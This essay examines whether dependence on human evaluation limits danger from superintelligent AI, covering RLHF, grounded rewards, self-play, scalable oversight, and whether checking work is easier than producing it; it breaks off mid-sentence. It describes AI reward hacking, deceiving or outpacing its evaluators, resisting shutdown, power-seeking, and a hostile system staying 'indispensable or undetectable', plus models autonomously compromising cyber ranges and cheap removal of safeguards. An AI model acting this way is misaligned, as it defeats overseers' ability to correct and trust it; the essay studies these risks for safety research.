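# Does the need for human evaluation limit the danger from superintelligent AI?

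## What does the argument say, and what must be true for it to work?

Superintelligence is AI that clearly outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Many researchers think such a system could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction. One reply is that a person must ultimately judge whether an AI's work is any good, however capable the AI becomes. If so, superintelligence might be less dangerous than it sounds, because people would always keep some control over it.

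### The standard case for danger

The case for danger rests on three claims: AI will far exceed human ability, its goals will probably differ from ours, and nearly any goal gives it a reason to gain power. *The Problem* (2024) makes this case at length. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence. MIRI points out that AI progress has not tended to pause at the human level. In the board game Go, for example, AI went in about a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. Developers also lack a reliable way to put chosen goals into a system. Training acts on outward behaviour, and MIRI expects the goals that form inside the system to match the intended ones only roughly, much as a taste for sugar only roughly matches good nutrition.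 A system that pursued the wrong goal well would have reason to collect resources and to stop people from switching it off or changing its goal.

Versions of this reasoning are common. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of opinions about AI risk, traces it in the arguments of 12 speakers. Critics dispute every step. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, wrote out the steps to identify gaps in them. She notes that a machine could push towards an outcome without seizing every opportunity to bring it about, and that a future run by an AI with slightly wrong values might be no worse than one run by other humans. The claim about power has problems too. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that a leading theorem defines power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, which an agent that selflessly wanted to benefit humanity could also seek.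 Rose Hadshar's 2023 review of the evidence, quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), found little reason for extreme confidence on either side.

The argument from human evaluation does not depend on how these disputes are resolved. Someone could accept all three claims and still think that human evaluation can keep the AI's ability from causing harm.

### The premises

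No canonical text sets this argument out in full. Its parts appear in different places, mostly in the work of people with other questions in mind. Put together, they run like this:

1. AI needs a kind of judgement that only people can supply.
2. Without that judgement, a system cannot produce work that people value, or cannot get beyond some level.
3. People can supply only so much of it, and only as well as they understand the work.
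4. A system cannot do catastrophic harm without producing work that people value, or at least without the abilities such work takes.
5. So the need for human evaluation limits the danger.

"Judgement" in the first premise can mean several things, and each meaning gives a different argument.

In the argument from values, humans define what is good, so they are its final arbiter. Unlike whether a bridge stands, whether a town is pleasant to live in depends on the people who live there. Sophie Bridgers defends part of this idea in a discussion of *Human-AI Complementarity*, a post she co-wrote. Suppose an AI drafts a constitution, a written set of principles for AI to follow. Bridgers told a critic that even when AI gets very smart, humans "ultimately need to be in the loop" to decide whether that constitution is reasonable. The critic answered that if an AI can accurately predict what people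 would decide, nobody has to ask them. The stronger claim that people are right by definition about their own preferences would not settle this disagreement, because an AI could still predict their answers.

The argument from training is that a system that learns from people's scores may never learn to do better than people can recognise. David Silver and Richard Sutton, in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), write that relying on human prejudgement usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance. They therefore recommend using scores that come from the environment instead. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, defends a related argument, that AI cannot become superintelligent in every domain without feedback from customers, voters and the rest of the world outside the laboratory.

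The argument from approval holds that people limit AI's effects because they decide what to buy, adopt or permit, and work they reject goes unused. The investor Balaji Srinivasan gave a short version in remarks listed in Marginal Revolution's *Balaji on AI*. He said the new bottleneck is "prompting and verifying", because AI does tasks "middle-to-middle, not end-to-end". A person has to say what is wanted and check the result, so businesses spend their money on those steps.

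Srinivasan was writing about work rather than catastrophe. In the same list he dismisses the idea of a single AI that turns everyone into paperclips, but his reason is that many strong models will balance one another. His longer essay, *AI is polytheistic, not monotheistic*, is closer to the safety argument. In it he gives the need for prompting and verifying as one of several reasons to call today's AI constrained rather than omnipotent, and he accepts that these constraints may not last. In April 2026, in a16z's *Balaji on Why AI Raises the Cost of Verification*, he was still discussing the economy, saying that AI makes things cheaper to create and more expensive to check. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* gives a fuller account of how people and institutions slow adoption.

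### The gap every version has to close

Every version of the argument depends on premise 4, which is easy to miss. A cook needs feedback from diners to learn what they enjoy, but not to set fire to the kitchen. Similarly, a system needs human evaluation to produce what people value, but it may not need any to affect the world.

Premises 1 to 3 support the claim that there is no valued work without human evaluation, but the conclusion requires that there be no catastrophe without human evaluation. A defender therefore has to add that there is no catastrophe without valued work. This added premise is about how harm happens, so no fact about who defines value can establish it.

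*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes systems that only make recommendations to people from systems that directly control something, such as an industrial process. The first kind typically has limited potential for harm, while the second can do harm that people cannot necessarily correct. The paper's running example is an office-cleaning robot, which might put a wet mop into an electrical outlet without anyone having approved it.

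Each version would close the gap in a different way.

| Argument | What people supply | What would make it limit the danger |
|---|---|---|
| From values | The standard of what is good | The system aims to meet that standard and leaves the verdict to people |
| From training | The scores a system learns from | The skills needed to gain power come only from training that people score |
| From approval | Purchase, adoption, permission | Money, machines and network access reach the system only through people who check first |

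There is a case for the table's last column. In MIRI's account, a hostile superintelligence would make itself "indispensable or undetectable" until it could act decisively. An undetectable system bypasses its evaluators. But to become indispensable, a system has to do work that people keep approving, perhaps for years, and during that time they have some control over it. However, approval also leads people to give the system more access, since every good result is a reason to give it more work with fewer checks.

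### When people do the evaluating

How much control people have over an AI depends partly on when they check its behaviour. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* that oversight today "bottoms out in human judgement", and someone or something must catch harmful behaviour in training, in evaluation and in deployment. These stages resemble those of learning to drive, where an instructor corrects the learner, an examiner decides whether the learner may drive alone, and the police watch the road after that.

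Evaluation during training changes the system, so training can build evaluation errors into it, as Shi and colleagues warn about judgements that people make under time pressure. Before release, developers evaluate the system without changing it. They use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, and other trials to decide whether to release it. According to *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), the heads of the leading AI developers increasingly see evaluation, rather than capability, as the bottleneck to safe and productive deployment. Once a system is in use, people can see its real work and the consequences, though it may produce far more than anyone can read.

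The argument from training concerns only human evaluation during training, while the argument from approval concerns testing before release and monitoring afterward. A limit at one stage may not hold at another. A system that learned without human scores may still have to pass a human test before release, and a system that passed a careful test may then run for months without anyone checking it.

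### How judgement enters training

A reward is the score that a training process uses to make some behaviour more likely. A dog that gets a treat for sitting will sit more often, and it learns from the treat, not from the owner's reasons for giving it. With language models, a common procedure is to have the model answer the same question several times, score the answers, and shift the model towards those that beat the average. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, give the formula for one widely used method, group relative policy optimization. If answer $i$ earns reward $r_i$, the push towards or away from it is

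$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If four answers score 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the good answers get a push of +1 and the bad ones get −1. The formula doesn't depend on who or what produced the scores.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, the scores come from a model of what people like. An optician does something similar by asking which of two lenses is clearer, because patients can compare lenses even if they could never write a prescription. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed contractors pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, from video games and simulated robots. The contractors picked the better clip. A second network then learned a reward that predicted their choices, on the assumption that

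$$P(\text{clip 1 preferred}) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the predicted rewards summed over each clip. A lead of one point means that people should prefer the clip about 73% of the time. Because the robot trained against the predicted reward, people had to judge less than 1% of its interactions. About an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a movement for which the researchers saw no clear way to write a reward by hand.

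*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the language-model version in three steps. Developers first train a model to follow instructions, then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally optimise the language model against the reward model. RLHF dominated this later phase of training when ChatGPT appeared, but it is now one of several components, some of which need no human preferences.

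An LLM judge is a language model that scores another model's outputs in place of a person. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), strong models agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with one another. People still set the standard, but a person no longer looks at each answer.

A verifiable reward also removes the need for a judge, because an automatic check, such as a proof checker, a test suite or a game result, determines whether an output succeeds. *Tulu 3* (2024) keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a verification function. No such check exists for open-ended tasks, where quality is a matter of judgement.

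Yang and colleagues rank these methods by how much people must keep supplying while a system learns, from most to least. At the first level, every training item comes with a human answer or verdict. Reward models and LLM judges come next, because they reuse human criteria across many items. At higher levels, rewards come from test results and game outcomes, or from the model's own confidence and the agreement among its answers. Above that, the system also generates or selects its own tasks. At the highest level, which is an ideal and not a description of current practice, tasks, rewards and system all develop together. People still set aims and safety limits there and audit from outside, but the argument from training requires more than that, namely a steady supply of human judgement without which learning stalls.

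Most of these scores are stand-ins for what people want, and a system can sometimes raise the score without doing the job. Researchers call this reward hacking. If designers reward Amodei and colleagues' cleaning robot for seeing no mess, it might disable its vision. Goodhart's law describes the broader pattern, in which a measure that tracks a goal well tends to stop tracking it once someone aims at the measure. For example, a robot that cleans more usually uses more bleach, but a robot rewarded for using bleach may pour it down the drain. Judge hacking is reward hacking that exploits the systematic errors of a human or model judge. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews accounts of the danger, including one in which RLHF itself encourages reward hacking and, later, unwanted power-seeking.

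Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI on tasks that people cannot judge well unaided. In 2016 the main obstacle was the time that evaluation took. A user could judge how well a robot had cleaned an office by inspecting it for a few hours, but nobody can do that for every training example, so the robot has to learn from signs that are quicker to check, such as visible dirt. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) addresses a harder problem, which is how to supervise a model that knows things its supervisors do not. Its example, taken from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, is whether people with no medical training could get a language model to give only appropriate medical advice without consulting a clinician or the medical literature. Clinicians would assess the result at the end of each round. More inspection time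 would solve the office problem, but it would help much less when the supervisors cannot tell good medical advice from bad.

### Where critics attack

The objections are that AI could deceive, bypass or outpace its evaluators. A system deceives them if it wins approval for bad work, so that their verdicts no longer reflect what they value. It bypasses them if it learns from automatic checks or acts without waiting for permission. It outpaces them if it produces work faster than they can check it, or work they can't understand. When AI outpaces its evaluators, the scarcity of human judgement becomes a reason for people to stop checking, whereas premise 3 treats that scarcity as a brake on AI.

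## Does relying on human judgement limit what AI can do?

According to the argument from training, AI can improve only to about the level of what people can recognise as good. This view has serious defenders, but a well-known way around the limit is to let the system learn from results instead of human judgements.

### Skill needs practice, and practice needs a signal

Many researchers expect AI to take over AI research. Each model would then build a better successor, and on some forecasts AI would surpass the best humans at every mental task within about a year, mostly through work done inside the data centre. Reed rejects that forecast in *The Goodhart Singularity*, but warns at the start that the essay makes "bombastic claims".

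Reed thinks models get good at whatever they have had the chance to practise, which would explain why their abilities are so uneven. A model could outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam and still lose at noughts and crosses. Mechanize, a company that builds training tasks for AI developers, says each task takes one engineer a week to build and is meant to fix one observed failure. If a single general intelligence were emerging in these systems, developers should not have to fix failures one at a time.

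Practice only helps a learner who can tell success from failure. The internet holds an enormous record of actual programming work, but for most other jobs it holds descriptions and advice. For example, there is plenty of online strategy advice for the card game Dominion, so a language model learns to write convincing advice, which is a different skill from winning. Reed compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. He argues that for most tasks, only the actions of voters, customers and markets show whether the work was any good.

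Reed argues that even an algorithm that learns from less data would still need some, and for many tasks no usable record exists. He doesn't think simulation would help much either, because an AI that has never run a restaurant cannot tell whether its simulated restaurant is realistic. Companies also can't collect all of their customers' preferences in advance, since many take shape only when someone offers the customers something. Reed credits this point to the economist Friedrich Hayek and illustrates it with Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours to play. He spends weeks planning for each game, and the plan is useless by about the fifth minute.

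The remaining option is a system that learns on the job, as people do. Reed doubts that AI researchers in a sealed data centre could design one, because they would need a wide range of real problems to test whether one learning method works better than another. Reed thinks they would instead produce a "Goodhart Singularity", in which test scores keep rising without any improvement in ability outside the laboratory.

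Reed expects superintelligence to arrive through slow, expensive deployment across the economy, and he thinks the world will almost certainly not look normal in fifty years. So his argument implies a limit on how fast and how secretly AI can improve, but little about where improvement stops. People have some control while developers depend on them for data, but every customer who supplies data helps to remove the limit. Developers might not need many customers, since a company could, as Reed mentions, recreate parts of the economy itself, for instance by building factories and recording the workers. One reader replied that companies would start with the industries where deployment is easiest, and that general ability would grow from there.

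### What automatic tests miss

Reed's main evidence comes from programming, the field where he thinks AI has the best data. He writes that the people who maintain the software and decide which changes to accept would reject almost half of the AI submissions that pass a benchmark's automatic grader.

In the study behind this figure, four active maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed 296 changes written by AI models. Most of the changes had already passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark made from real problems in open-source software. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. Even after the researchers adjusted for this inconsistency, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the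 tests. Some had poor style or broke other parts of the program, and some did not fix the problem.

A model trained only against such tests could therefore get better at passing them without getting much better at the job. The study found weak evidence that this was happening, since test scores rose faster from model to model than maintainers' approval did. But the gap doesn't show a limit on what the models can do, because they had one attempt each and couldn't revise their work in response to comments, as a human programmer normally would. The researchers expect that better prompting could fix many of the faults. The newest models in the study, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025. Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that programmers often write tests to confirm one particular change, so a model that solves the problem another way can fail.

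### Letting results set the reward

Silver and Sutton agree with Reed that human judgement can hold a system back, but they think developers can remove the obstacle. They blame prejudgement, which happens when an expert scores an action before anyone has seen its results. Suppose a system proposes a strategy that is better than the expert realises. The expert gives it a below-average score, and training pushes the system away from that strategy. With enough training, the system becomes very good at doing what the expert already thought was right.

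They propose "grounded" rewards, which are based on measurements of what happened. A health assistant could learn from a user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity, and a system searching for stronger materials could learn from measurements of their strength. In a talk reported by Physics World, Silver compared current methods to a student cramming for an exam, and learning from experience to a baby exploring its world.

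People can still provide a grounded reward, which is one that measures the consequences of an action. Someone who has eaten a cake can report whether it was tasty, while a chef who rates the recipe in advance is prejudging it. The argument from training tends to confuse relying on people to judge results with being limited to ideas they would approve in advance. A system that relies on eaters to judge its cakes can still discover a recipe that every chef would have rejected.

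To keep such a system useful, Silver and Sutton suggest learning at two levels. The user states a goal, such as getting fitter, and a neural network turns measurements into a reward. The system then trains against that reward, while the user's satisfaction adjusts the network. In symbols, if $\theta$ stands for the network's settings, $R_\theta$ for the reward it produces and $U$ for the user's satisfaction, the aim is

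$$\max_\theta \; U(\pi_\theta), \qquad \text{where } \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi R_\theta(\pi)$$

In the inner problem, the system learns the behaviour $\pi_\theta$ that earns the most reward, which may take millions of steps that nobody watches. The outer problem requires only an occasional judgement from the user. Silver and Sutton expect a small amount of human data to support a large amount of learning, so a shortage of human judgement would slow this system much less than it slows one that needs a person to score every answer.

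They accept that this would give people fewer opportunities to step in and might make the systems harder to interpret. They hope users could correct a bad reward in time, for example before a system that makes paperclips uses up the Earth's resources, but they offer no guarantee. A reply, *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees that systems of this kind could be very powerful but "strenuously" disagrees that anyone knows how to make them care about human welfare. Neither side expects a shortage of human approval to keep the systems weak.

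### How self-play worked in Go

The best historical case for Silver and Sutton is self-play, in which a program improves by playing against itself. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had first studied records of human games. Its successor AlphaZero started with only the rules. Before each move, its neural network estimated which moves were promising and who would win. A search then looked ahead from those moves and usually found better ones. At the end of the game the rules determined the winner, and training adjusted the network to reduce its error:

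$$\text{error} = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a$$

Here $z$ is the result, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and $v$ is the result the network predicted. If it predicted 0.8, the first term is 0.04 after a win and 3.24 after a loss, so the network changes much more after a loss. The second term compares the network's first guess about each move, $p_a$, with the weight the search gave that move, $\pi_a$. (The full formula also has a term that keeps the network's internal weights small.) Nobody has to judge whether a move was good. The opponent improves at the same rate as the learner, so the games never become too easy to learn from.

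A human rater would have hindered AlphaGo. In its second game against Lee, professional commentators at first suspected that its 37th move was a mistake, but AlphaGo went on to win. After facing a later version, the leading player Ke Jie said that no human had "touched the edge of the truth of Go" (quoted in Nielsen, 2025, *ASI existential risk*). Strategies that AlphaZero found have since changed how people play.

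Go shows that a system can far exceed its makers' judgement when the rules determine who wins, but problems outside games may not have such rules. Silver and Sutton themselves write that systems of this type never moved from closed problems with exact rewards to open-ended ones. Mathematics was an early step in that direction. AlphaProof, another DeepMind system, began with around a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by working with a program that checks proofs.

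### Checkable work in 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results produced by AI. They included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems even a slight improvement on the standard approximation methods is as hard as any problem in the large class NP. Aaronson (2026) reported in *The Mathocalypse* that Lean, a program that checks whether each step of a proof follows from the ones before, had certified the proof, and that people had so far understood almost none of the new proofs. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who is married to Aaronson, had worked for years towards a proof of the conjecture. She found the paper impossible to read without AI help, complained of irrelevant citations, and called the central construction "alien craziness".

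If Moshkovitz's first impression had been the reward, training would have discouraged this proof. Lean accepted it because the steps were valid. The following month, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean. It is a stronger form of the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) expects that mathematicians will need years to reconstruct the ideas. He also notes that no AI result with a Lean certificate has needed a retraction, while several without one have. People still have to choose the problems, make sure that the formal statement means what they intended, and repair the checker, but they can do all of this without understanding the proof. Aaronson thinks the checker still has faults that a sufficiently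 motivated AI could exploit.

Computer security has a similar property, because an attacker either gets into a system or doesn't. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for them to attack. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models compromised its hardest range in every completed run, without human help. AISI had not deliberately planted a route in. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded, and no model had completed AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company until April.

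According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. A real company with alert defenders would be harder to attack, because in the test AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the models a head start. Even so, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The result doesn't show how the models learned to do this, but a network that registers a break-in automatically could also let a model practise without a human judge.

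### Work that people have to judge

If human judgement does hold AI back, the effect should appear in work that has no automatic check. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

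AI still fell short on most of these projects in the same month that it proved the Riemann hypothesis, which someone who believes in the ceiling can cite as evidence. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), likewise see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. But the score on the index rose more than sixteenfold in about a year, and a system near its ceiling would not improve that much. Reed could answer that developers gained many customers during that year and learned from them. The scores alone don't show whether the improvement came from customers, from better training on checkable tasks, or from both.

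A single model can be very good at breaking into a simulated network and still fail most of the ordinary jobs that clients would pay for. GPT-6 Astra compromised Zero Energy in every completed run, but scored about 21% on the Remote Labor Index in Anthropic's results. The argument from human evaluation works only if dangerous ability depends on the ability to do work that people value, and in this model the dangerous ability came first.

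Human verdicts are also a flawed way to look for a ceiling on AI capability, because they can become unreliable once AI surpasses the judges. In *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, Manheim imagines someone in 1970 asking grandmasters to grade the moves of chess programs. The grades would have ranked the programs well for decades. By the late 1990s they would have started to fail, because the grandmasters' preferred move was no longer always the winning one, and ten years later they would have been meaningless. Chess avoids this problem because programs can be ranked by playing one another.

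Medicine has no such contest. If a system finds a cancer on a scan where no doctor can see one, it will appear to be wrong unless somebody checks on the patient a year later. If it recommends a better treatment that doctors believe is wrong, they will reject it and may never find out that it was better. When the system is rewarded according to doctors' verdicts, that rejection trains it to give worse advice, as Silver and Sutton fear. A system rewarded for improving patients' health can surpass the doctors, but a test that doctors mark won't reveal it. The Remote Labor Index has a similar limitation, since it counts work that is at least as good as a professional's but doesn't measure how much better it is. So when people see no superhuman performance in a field, the AI may not be capable of it, or people may be unable to recognise it.

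### Are dangerous abilities easy to check?

If the need for human judgement limits how good AI can get at some tasks, that limit makes AI safer only if it applies to the abilities that could cause a catastrophe. Those abilities differ a good deal in how easily an AI system could practise them.

| Ability | Sign of success | What makes practice hard |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking into computers | Access to the target | Little, because a simulated network allows many attempts |
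| Making money | The account balance | Real markets react, and mistakes are expensive |
| Persuading people | A payment, a vote, a signature | It takes many real people, some of whom will notice |
| Designing weapons | A physical test | Laboratories, materials and time |
| Seizing political power | Control of a government | Very few attempts, each in different conditions |

Reed's argument is strongest for the abilities at the bottom of the table. He doubts that a model would learn how to become president by perfectly predicting the text of a political biography, and nobody can practise seizing power thousands of times. He also doubts that a future model could design a better military drone without getting advice from people at the front and watching its first prototypes crash. Silver and Sutton similarly point out that drugs still need real trials, however clever their design, and they think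 such delays may naturally slow AI's self-improvement.

In every row, though, an event shows success, so no one has to judge whether the work was good. A con artist learns from which victims pay, even though the victims aren't evaluating the con. Persuasion requires contact with people, as Reed would expect, but not their informed approval. The limit in these cases comes from controlling a system's access to markets, laboratories and the public, not from judging its work. Lack of access slows the system down, and contact with the world gives people opportunities to notice something wrong.

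A system might also acquire a dangerous skill without practising it, if what it learned on checkable tasks carried over to others. Manheim expects some of it to carry over, and thinks superhuman ability may therefore appear in fields where people cannot easily check it. Reed sees little evidence of this, since developers have spent well over a year on reinforcement learning and still seem to add skills piece by piece. The disagreement matters most for AI research. Reed exempts coding from his argument because AI companies are their own customers for it. But research also takes judgement about which ideas are worth trying, and Baig, Joren and Benton's *TASTE* (2026) found models worse than experts at choosing between safety proposals. If skill at code and mathematics does carry over to strategy and persuasion, a shortage of human feedback would offer little protection.

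### When the evaluator wants the harm

The evaluators discussed so far want a good outcome. In Nielsen's example, however, a member of a doomsday cult asks a superintelligence to design a lethal virus and help release it, and the system complies. The system has not deceived or bypassed its evaluator. The cultist wanted this result, understands it well enough to use it, and would give it the highest rating.

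The example has a precedent in Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s. It developed chemical and biological weapons and tried several times to use them. The attacks killed dozens of people and affected thousands, but achieved far less than the cult's leaders intended. Nielsen worries that superintelligence would give such groups the competence they have lacked. He thinks the basic danger is the power that these systems confer, whether a person or an out-of-control machine uses it. He does not deny that a machine could escape control, but he thinks people who find this implausible have wrongly dismissed the whole risk.

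Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to get around its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These refusals still depend on human judgement, but the developer's judgement has to overrule the user's. Nielsen expects such barriers to be unstable. Armed forces and open-source groups will set different limits, and the biologist Kevin Esvelt found that retraining an openly available model to be far more helpful with dangerous biology cost only a few hundred dollars.

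Nielsen also thinks AI systems have a clearer target when learning about the world than when learning to behave safely, because experiments give definite results, while safe behaviour depends on subjective, disputed standards. If so, a shortage of human judgement could make the danger worse, since it would slow the training of safeguards more than the discoveries those safeguards are meant to restrict.

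The sceptical answer that Nielsen respects most relies on governments rather than on the user or the model. Governments could control the equipment that makes genetic material, require companies to screen orders for dangerous sequences, and have the police and intelligence agencies watch for groups like Aum. He thinks this approach will work well in the short term, as it has for most earlier technologies, but doubts that it will still work if AI's abilities jump faster than institutions can adapt.

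## Is checking work easier than producing it?

People can use their judgement to control a more capable system only if they can judge work they could not have done themselves. They already judge other people's work this way. A homeowner who knows nothing about plumbing can see that a leak has stopped, and a patient can tell that an operation has ended the pain. If the same holds for AI, evaluators could be far less capable than the systems they evaluate and still keep some control over them.

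### Where the idea comes from

Computer scientists have a precise version of this idea. Suppose someone has a list of 50 numbers and wants to know whether some of them add up to one million. Trying every combination would take $2^{50}$ sums, or about a quadrillion. But if a friend suggests 12 of the numbers, checking them takes only one sum.

This problem belongs to a class called NP, which contains the yes-or-no problems where a computer can quickly check the evidence for a "yes". The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve quickly. "Quickly" means that as the size of the problem, $n$, grows, the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. The number of combinations, $2^n$, grows much faster, since it doubles with every number added to the list. Every problem in P is also in NP. Most computer scientists believe that NP is larger, which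 would mean that some problems are easy to check but hard to solve.

In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike argues that evaluating work is easier than producing it in many areas of life. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and shoppers can choose a smartphone they could never build. Leike, who worked with Christiano on the backflip experiment, wants to use this gap because he expects RLHF to start failing once tasks become too hard for people to evaluate reliably.

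Leike's main example is a language model that writes an entire program. People are bad at finding all the bugs in a program, but a second model could point to a suspicious line and give an input that makes it go wrong. A person can then check this by running the program on that input, which is much easier than finding the bug. Leike accepts that there are exceptions. It is easier to encrypt a message than to break the encryption, and easier to sign your name than to tell whether a signature is genuine.

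The example works because the person only has to confirm that a bug exists, which a single failing input can prove. Confirming that a program has no bugs is much harder, because it requires ruling out failure on every possible input. Leike acknowledges that the second model might miss some of the problems. If a program had ten serious flaws and the model had a 90% chance of finding each one, independently of the others, it would find all ten only about 35% of the time. That may be good enough for a user who wants a program that mostly works, but not for protecting against an attacker, who needs only one of the flaws.

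### Programs that may never stop

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks the comparison between P and NP is weak evidence that checking is generally easier than solving. NP contains, by definition, only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the comparison shows only that checking is easier than solving for those problems.

His counterexample is that writing a program that halts, meaning one that eventually stops running, is easier than checking whether an arbitrary program halts. Anyone can write one that does, such as a single line that prints "hello", but no method can determine, for every program, whether it halts. For example, a program could search through every possible proof in arithmetic and stop if it finds a contradiction. To know whether it halts, you would have to know whether arithmetic is consistent.

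One answer is that an evaluator can reject anything unclear. If you ask for a program that halts and receive the one that searches for contradictions, you can send it back and ask for a simpler one. If you ask for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and get one that is 6.0000001 inches tall, you can ask for a taller pile instead of looking for a better ruler.

The other answer is that an evaluator has to judge only the program submitted, and so doesn't need a method that works for every program. The evaluator can require the program's author to supply a proof that it halts. If the proof is too hard to follow, the evaluator can reject that as well.

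These answers help only when the evaluator finds the work confusing. If a flawed program looks obviously fine, the evaluator has no reason to send it back. Wentworth's defenders therefore rely more on the presence of an adversary than on the mathematics of halting. Programmers can keep to techniques they understand, but reviewers have to deal with whatever they are sent, including code designed to fool them.

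The Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers compete to write code that looks innocent but does something harmful, provides some evidence on how well such tricks work. One defender of easy checking looked at some of the results and found that laypeople could recognise the attack fairly quickly once somebody pointed it out. A critic replied that tricks nobody can recognise would never appear among the known examples. The defender answered that you can still look for tricks that take an expert an hour, ten hours or a hundred hours to confirm, and that running the attack settles any dispute about whether it works. However, a plan that people can carry out only once can't be tested by running it.

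Cryptography suggests another way in which checking can take more work than producing. Before anyone could judge whether a cipher was secure, researchers had to discover the kinds of attack it might face. One participant in these debates guessed that designing AES, a widely used cipher, took perhaps a tenth of the effort that went into learning how to recognise a good one. Reviewing a new cipher may now be easy for an expert, but only because earlier researchers worked out much of what to check for.

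### What a buyer can and can't see

Wentworth thinks buyers face the same difficulty with ordinary goods. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he expects that if he researched his keyboard, desk, carpet or refrigerator in depth, he would usually find faults that make his life worse and that he would gladly have paid to remove. He didn't notice the faults when he bought the goods, so the manufacturers had little reason to fix them.

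Wentworth guesses that Paul Christiano disagrees because Christiano thinks solutions are generally easy to verify. Christiano did not reply in the discussion, and one commenter rejected the guess and said Christiano thinks it is hard to tell whether someone is good at their job. The disagreement is useful even if the guess is wrong, because the examples separate the properties people can check from the ones that matter to them.

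A shopper can easily check whether a refrigerator fits in the kitchen and keeps milk cold, but it is much harder to check whether the refrigerator is the best one by their own long-term values. One comment on the post points out that even a mathematical proof from an AI would not settle this. The proof would have to rest on assumptions about the shopper's values, and most people don't understand their own values well enough to spot a wrong assumption.

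More computing power would not help with the refrigerator, because nobody has written down what counts as a solution. The comparison with P and NP therefore does not fit, since everybody knows what counts as a solution to the problem with the list of 50 numbers, and the difficulty is finding one.

In the same comment's example, a company pays a contractor for part of an app, receives a large chunk of C code, and wants to know that it does the right thing and has no security holes. Formal verification tools can prove that code meets a precise description. But writing the description could take as much work as writing the code, and a security expert would still be suspicious of the tools' assumptions. The company can easily see that the app runs, but it might not discover a security hole until someone exploits it.

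Other readers of *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* were not persuaded. One said he could tell that his water bottle was watertight and his pepper grinder ground pepper, although he could make neither. Another said that hidden flaws matter to the argument only if building a better version would be easier than noticing them. That is a good defence of the claim that checking is easier than producing, but checking can still be too hard to do reliably. Inspecting a refrigerator is easier than building one, yet buyers may still miss a fault that annoys them for ten years.

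A missed fault in a refrigerator is rarely a disaster, but Wentworth argues that a dangerous AI could cause one if people couldn't check a single property that their survival depended on. His candidates include whether the system is deceiving people strategically, whether it is building another AI, and whether it understands "human" and "dead" as people do. A commenter replied that developers could still catch many simpler kinds of deception, and so learn that their training method was producing deceptive systems and should be changed. Imperfect checking may therefore reveal a general problem even if it would miss the most dangerous case.

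### A thousand proposals

A reviewer who judges individual pieces of work fairly well can still accept mostly bad work if good work is rare. Suppose an AI writes 1,000 research proposals, of which 10 are good, and a reviewer accepts 90% of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones (the false positive rate). The reviewer will accept 9 good proposals and about 50 bad ones, so only about 15% of the accepted proposals are good.

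The effect of a review is easiest to see in terms of odds:

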